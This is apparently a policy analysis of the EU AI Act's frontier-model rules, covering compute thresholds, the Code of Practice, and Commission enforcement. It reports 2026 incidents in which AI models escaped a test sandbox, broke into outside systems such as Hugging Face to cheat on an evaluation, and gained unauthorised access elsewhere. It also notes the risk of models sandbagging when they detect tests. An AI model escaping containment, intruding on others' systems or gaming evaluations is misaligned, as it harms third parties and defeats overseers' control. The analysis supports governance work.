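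The adopted text is arguably weaker than the draft on independent evaluation. Parliament had named independent experts in the binding article, as an example of a suitable method. The adopted Act mentions independent external testing only in a recital, as an alternative to internal testing where appropriate. In 2023 Parliament had said that the methods for outside audits were immature. Two years later the European Commission gave a similar reason for leniency, saying that its enforcement would take into account that "the ecosystem of external model evaluators is still developing". The Commission can ask for access to a model and evaluate it itself, but it doesn't have to, whereas Bas et al. wanted outside testers to evaluate every frontier model.

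The adopted Act also dropped the draft's public registration duty. A provider now records its computing resources in technical documentation, which the AI Office can see on request. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but does not specify what information the list should include about each model. Outside researchers are therefore entitled to less information about a model than under the draft, although a regulator may learn of the model sooner.

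*Foundation Models and the EU AI Act* (2024), by researchers at Stanford, measures this shift by sorting the Act's requirements for model developers. It counts 31, of which 87% are disclosures, and only one of these is to the public, a summary of the content used for training. The total depends on how finely one divides the text, and an earlier post by Stanford CRFM counted 25. The percentage also gives a line in a technical file the same weight as the duty to mitigate systemic risk, which could cost a company far more. The finding about who receives the information is stronger. The Stanford group notes that the Act gives independent auditors no right of access to models and has no channel for users and other outsiders to report harm. As a result, few people outside the Commission will be able to tell if a provider's account is wrong.

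### Is 10^25 still the right line?

Stanford CRFM reported that by August 2024, Epoch's estimates put eight models from seven developers above 10^25. This growth led Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) to recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The run in the earlier example would then need about eleven months to qualify, and GPT-4 would fall below the threshold. Sevilla was one of the study's four authors, and Bas is thanked in it for comments. The recommended threshold was a hundred times the 10^24 that Bas had proposed two years earlier.

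The change is less inconsistent than it looks, because a threshold meant to cover the most advanced models has to rise with the largest training runs. Erben and colleagues want it to cover only the top 10 to 20 models. They argue that 10^25 catches older ones that probably pose no systemic risk and would take up the regulator's limited time. They suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, or keeping it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known run.

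If the aim is to cover every model with a given dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. Bas cited an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of language ability every 5 to 13 months. At that rate, two years after GPT-4 a developer could match it with between 8 × 10^23 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the Act's threshold. The Act's definition refers to "the most advanced models", which suggests that the aim is instead to watch the frontier. That is reasonable for spotting new dangers early, but an ability can then leave the upper tier because it needs less compute, just when more people can get hold of it.

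Newer training methods raise a different problem by weakening the link between compute and capability. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) pointed out that laws such as the Act are based on the assumption that progress comes mainly from pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Reasoning models gain much of their ability in other ways, including by computing for longer before they answer. Caputo thought the threshold might not capture these gains unless regulators interpreted "cumulative" computation quite broadly.

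The Commission's guidelines, published a few months later, broadened what counts as training compute. They include in principle all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including later training and the generation of private synthetic data, even data that the developer discards. This answers much of Caputo's objection. The guidelines do not count the compute a model uses to answer users, since that is not training. They also do not require a provider that trains a small model to imitate a large one, a process called distillation, to count the compute that trained the large model. A distilled model could therefore be highly capable and still fall below 10^25, in which case the Commission would have to notice it and designate it.

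Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object to the category itself. They argue that a modest model built into critical infrastructure could do more damage to society than a huge model that few institutions rely on. This is a good argument against treating the Act's upper tier as a full account of systemic risk. It is weaker against the purpose Bas and colleagues had in mind, which was to catch models whose abilities are dangerous in themselves.

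Biological models are harder to dismiss on those grounds. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examined ESM3, a family of protein-design models, the smallest of which anyone can download. They judged that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, including designing and weaponising the agent. They acknowledge that this judgement is subjective, and they cite other researchers who doubt that such tools add much to the real danger.

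Their legal point does not depend on that dispute. Only a general-purpose model can enter the upper tier, and the Commission's guidelines give two signs of such a model: more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute, and the ability to generate language or to turn text into images or video. ESM3 works with protein sequences and structures. The guidelines allow for exceptions, but they give models of "physical systems" as an example of what falls outside the category. Yet Annex XIII, which sets out the criteria for designating a model, mentions biological sequences as a type of input. The legislators seem to have wanted the Commission to consider such models, but its guidelines make that difficult.

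Bas had warned in 2023 that the Act might not be fit to regulate some narrow models with dangerous uses, and suggested that their providers report any training data on biological sequences or cyberattacks. American rules at the time set a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The EU adopted neither approach. Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission designate ESM3 under a broader reading of "general-purpose" and revise its guidelines to match, which it could do without new legislation. They also suggest export controls on such models, or an amendment to let the Commission designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. The amendment would take longer, but it would give such designations a firmer legal basis than a broader reading of "general-purpose" would.

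## The Code of Practice and the first months of enforcement

Article 55 obliges providers of the most capable models to evaluate them and mitigate their risks, but leaves the methods to later documents. The most detailed of these is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* of July 2025, a voluntary text that independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its Safety and Security chapter, which contains ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. Its two other chapters, on transparency and copyright, are open to all providers of general-purpose models.

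The chapter includes much of what Bas and colleagues had wanted on assessment and post-deployment control, the two areas where they found the draft's duties most inadequate. This is partly because Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2023 expert survey, was one of the chapter's vice-chairs.

### What a signatory does before release

A signatory first writes a framework describing how it will assess and reduce risks. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model has met the condition for the upper tier, and at least two weeks before release. It must also estimate in the framework when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has now, which gives the AI Office a little of the early warning that Bas, Salinas, Tinoco and Sevilla hoped to get from reporting.

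The company then identifies the model's risks. Every signatory must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The company must also look for other risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm.

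The next step is model evaluation, which must be at least state of the art and include open-ended exploration, since a fixed list of questions can miss unexpected abilities. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as skilfully as the relevant attackers could, and guard against a model that performs badly on purpose because it has detected the test. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. The survey statements that nearly every expert endorsed in 2023 lacked this kind of detail.

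The company compares the results with risk tiers it defined in advance. For cyberattacks, it might set one tier at helping a novice exploit a known flaw and a higher one at breaking into a well-defended network without human help. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The company adds a safety margin for errors in the tests and safeguards that may fail, then decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must not proceed. It has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and where necessary hold the model back, restrict access to it or withdraw it.

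This is much more than the "appropriate levels" of safety in Parliament's draft, but the company still sets the tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable. It doesn't need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model, but it normally has to send the office a report explaining its decision by the day of release. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days later, as long as the company sends an interim version without delay.

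### Outside evaluators

Bas had asked for independent experts to evaluate every frontier model. The Code requires this of signatories, in addition to their own tests, except in two cases. It does not count evaluators as independent if they depend on the company financially.

One exception covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model on the risk in question. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences that don't materially increase the risk, and the company must know of no other reason to think it more dangerous. This spares a company from commissioning new tests for every small variant, and it should rarely apply to models that advance the frontier. The weak point is the choice of reference model. A company can use one released before July 2025 that never went through the Code's assessment,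 as long as it has no reasonable grounds to consider that model's risks unacceptable.

The other exception applies when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The company must search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk, and justify the lack of an external evaluation in its report. This exception addresses the shortage of auditors that had worried Parliament in 2023 while keeping the rule. But the company itself decides whether candidates are qualified, so one that applies strict standards could find fewer evaluators than one that is willing to be evaluated.

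### Monitoring and incident reports

After release, a signatory must gather information on the model's capabilities, behaviour and effects. Samwald and colleagues list eleven methods, among them logs that protect users' privacy, rewards for people who find flaws, and searches of public forums for signs of misuse. The signatory must consider the list but need not adopt any particular method. The same flexibility applies to safeguards such as filtering what users ask or giving only vetted users access at first. The Code therefore requires somewhat less than the monitored logs and contingency plans Bas had wanted.

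The Code goes further than Bas on outside scrutiny after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This gives some independent auditors the access that Stanford's researchers found missing from the Act, but only to signatories' models, and the companies set the criteria for choosing evaluators.

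For reports of serious incidents, the Code sets time limits that depend on what the model's involvement led to:

| Consequence | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

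The period starts when the company learns of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

### Who signed, and what signing is worth

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the Code in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

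Article 55 still binds Meta despite its refusal to sign the Code, because it applies to every provider in the upper tier. A company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies. Signing gives a company a more predictable way to show this, but under the Code's own terms adherence is not conclusive evidence, and the Commission can still find a breach. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore overstates the benefit when it writes that signatories enjoy a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act.

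### The Commission's powers

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, an analysis in Lawfare, describes three powers, each stronger than the last.

The Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the documents do not settle whether the provider complies, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Article 93 lets it request corrective measures, up to restricting the model, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it. A provider that refuses can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according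 to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The 3% limit therefore applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. Ignoring a request for information is punishable in itself, and the powers apply wherever the company has its headquarters, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

These powers fix a serious weakness in Parliament's draft. As worded, Article 93 lets the Commission request a withdrawal where "necessary and appropriate", without first proving a breach of the law. The powers also belong to one European body rather than to national authorities.

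Placing the AI Office within the Commission reduced its independence, because the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading providers are based. A decision to recall an American model would be hard to separate from those negotiations.

The office is also small for its task. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The office has since gained a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The channels partly address another of Stanford's criticisms, that outsiders had no way to report harm.

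### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking skills. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing models and datasets. Stan reported that the models did this to cheat on the evaluation. The paper had treated testing as protection against dangerous models, but in this case the harm occurred during a test.

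A leading member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog. The complaint is only partly fair, because OpenAI did report the incident to the AI Office, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms. It fits another case better. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on this. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

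News accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third case, in which thousands of its agents allegedly took over a German website, also in May. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quoted a Commission spokesman as saying that OpenAI had sent an incident report. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that the company had not reported the website incident. The spokesman may have been referring to the report on Hugging Face.

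The law is part of the difficulty. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers the harms in the table above except for cybersecurity breaches, which the Code adds. A company could therefore argue that a break-in with no lasting damage falls outside the Act, even if it had promised under the Code to report serious breaches. The Code also lets the company make the initial judgement of whether an incident is serious. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, since the one incident it clearly reported was the worst of those known.

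### From questions to possible investigations

On 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler, they went to providers of general-purpose models, and those in the upper tier received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. This wider compliance check came before the more specific questions about the break-ins.

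The Commission's tone then hardened. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reported that a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, had told providers on 11 September to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power of recall. By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). One of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

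In November the Commission asked both companies for more information: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This matters because the Code's monitoring provisions assume that a company can follow what its model is doing.

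On 6 December the Commission was "currently assessing" the replies, and Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In the fifteen weeks since the first requests, the Commission had only used its new powers over these companies to request information, as far as is publicly known. That is a defensible start for a new regulator that will need a solid record if a company challenges it in court, but it is slow for an industry that releases new models every few months.

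### Models that stay inside the company

Bot Mutiny notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The main obstacle to coverage is the Act's exemption for work done before a model reaches the market, since OpenAI's models were undergoing an internal test. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026), Herbosch and Hannes Bastians conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

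Whether the duties apply depends largely on the model's commercial status. One of the two models was OpenAI's flagship, and if a model is already on sale in the EU, its provider can hardly describe every later test as development before release. The Commission also treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with its main training run, which supports applying the duties to a model that a company intends to sell. The hardest case is a model the company never offers to anyone. The Commission's reading of the Act covers some models used only internally, but probably not one used purely for research. This leaves a gap, since a company that considers a model too dangerous to sell has good reason to keep it for its own use.

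The Code covers more of a developer's internal activity than the Act does. Signatories promise to proceed with a model's "development", sale or "use" only if they find the risk acceptable, and "use" includes their own. They also promise to track and report incidents throughout the model's life. But because the Code is a means of showing compliance with the Act, these commitments would be difficult to enforce for a model the Act does not cover.

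The Code's safeguards are also weaker during development. It requires the full assessment at least before release, but until then a signatory can rely on lighter tests that need not meet the same standards. Samwald and colleagues mention sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain a model, only as a way to stop the model from copying itself out of the company. OpenAI's models harmed an outsider without needing to copy themselves. The compulsory category of "loss of control" is broad enough to include such an attack, but a company would have to apply it before the test began.

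The Commission's strongest powers do not solve this problem either. Withdrawing a model from the European market would protect its users there but would not stop the company from running it on its own computers in California.

### Taking the provider's word

In November 2026 three policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, called on EU leaders in an open letter to enforce the frontier rules in full. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell also signed. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories complained that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as those about compute use and evaluation results.

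The complaint is accurate. A provider calculates its own training compute, sets its own risk tiers and decides which incidents are serious. Its report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples help an expert spot a badly designed test, but they don't show whether the provider left out an inconvenient one.

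The Act already gives the Commission the legal power to verify these claims, so what it mainly lacks is people and expertise. If each of the four compulsory risks takes 20 business days to evaluate, a single team assessing them in turn would need 80 business days, about four months, for one model. A unit of 36 people could run several evaluations at once, but it could not repeat every company's work. It will have to choose which claims to test, and the incidents are a reason to start with how well companies contain their models during evaluations.

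### High-risk rules delayed

Bas and colleagues had held up the rules for high-risk systems as the stronger approach because they require conformity assessments. Most of those rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, the same day the Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment or border control, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

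The frontier duties, which Bas and colleagues had feared might become "mere recommendations", were therefore enforceable first. The rules for high-risk systems were delayed partly because their technical standards were not ready. Bas and colleagues had suggested relying on such standards for foundation models too, but the frontier rules could use the Code instead, which its drafters wrote in about nine months. The drawback of this faster route is that companies can decline to sign a code, as Meta did.
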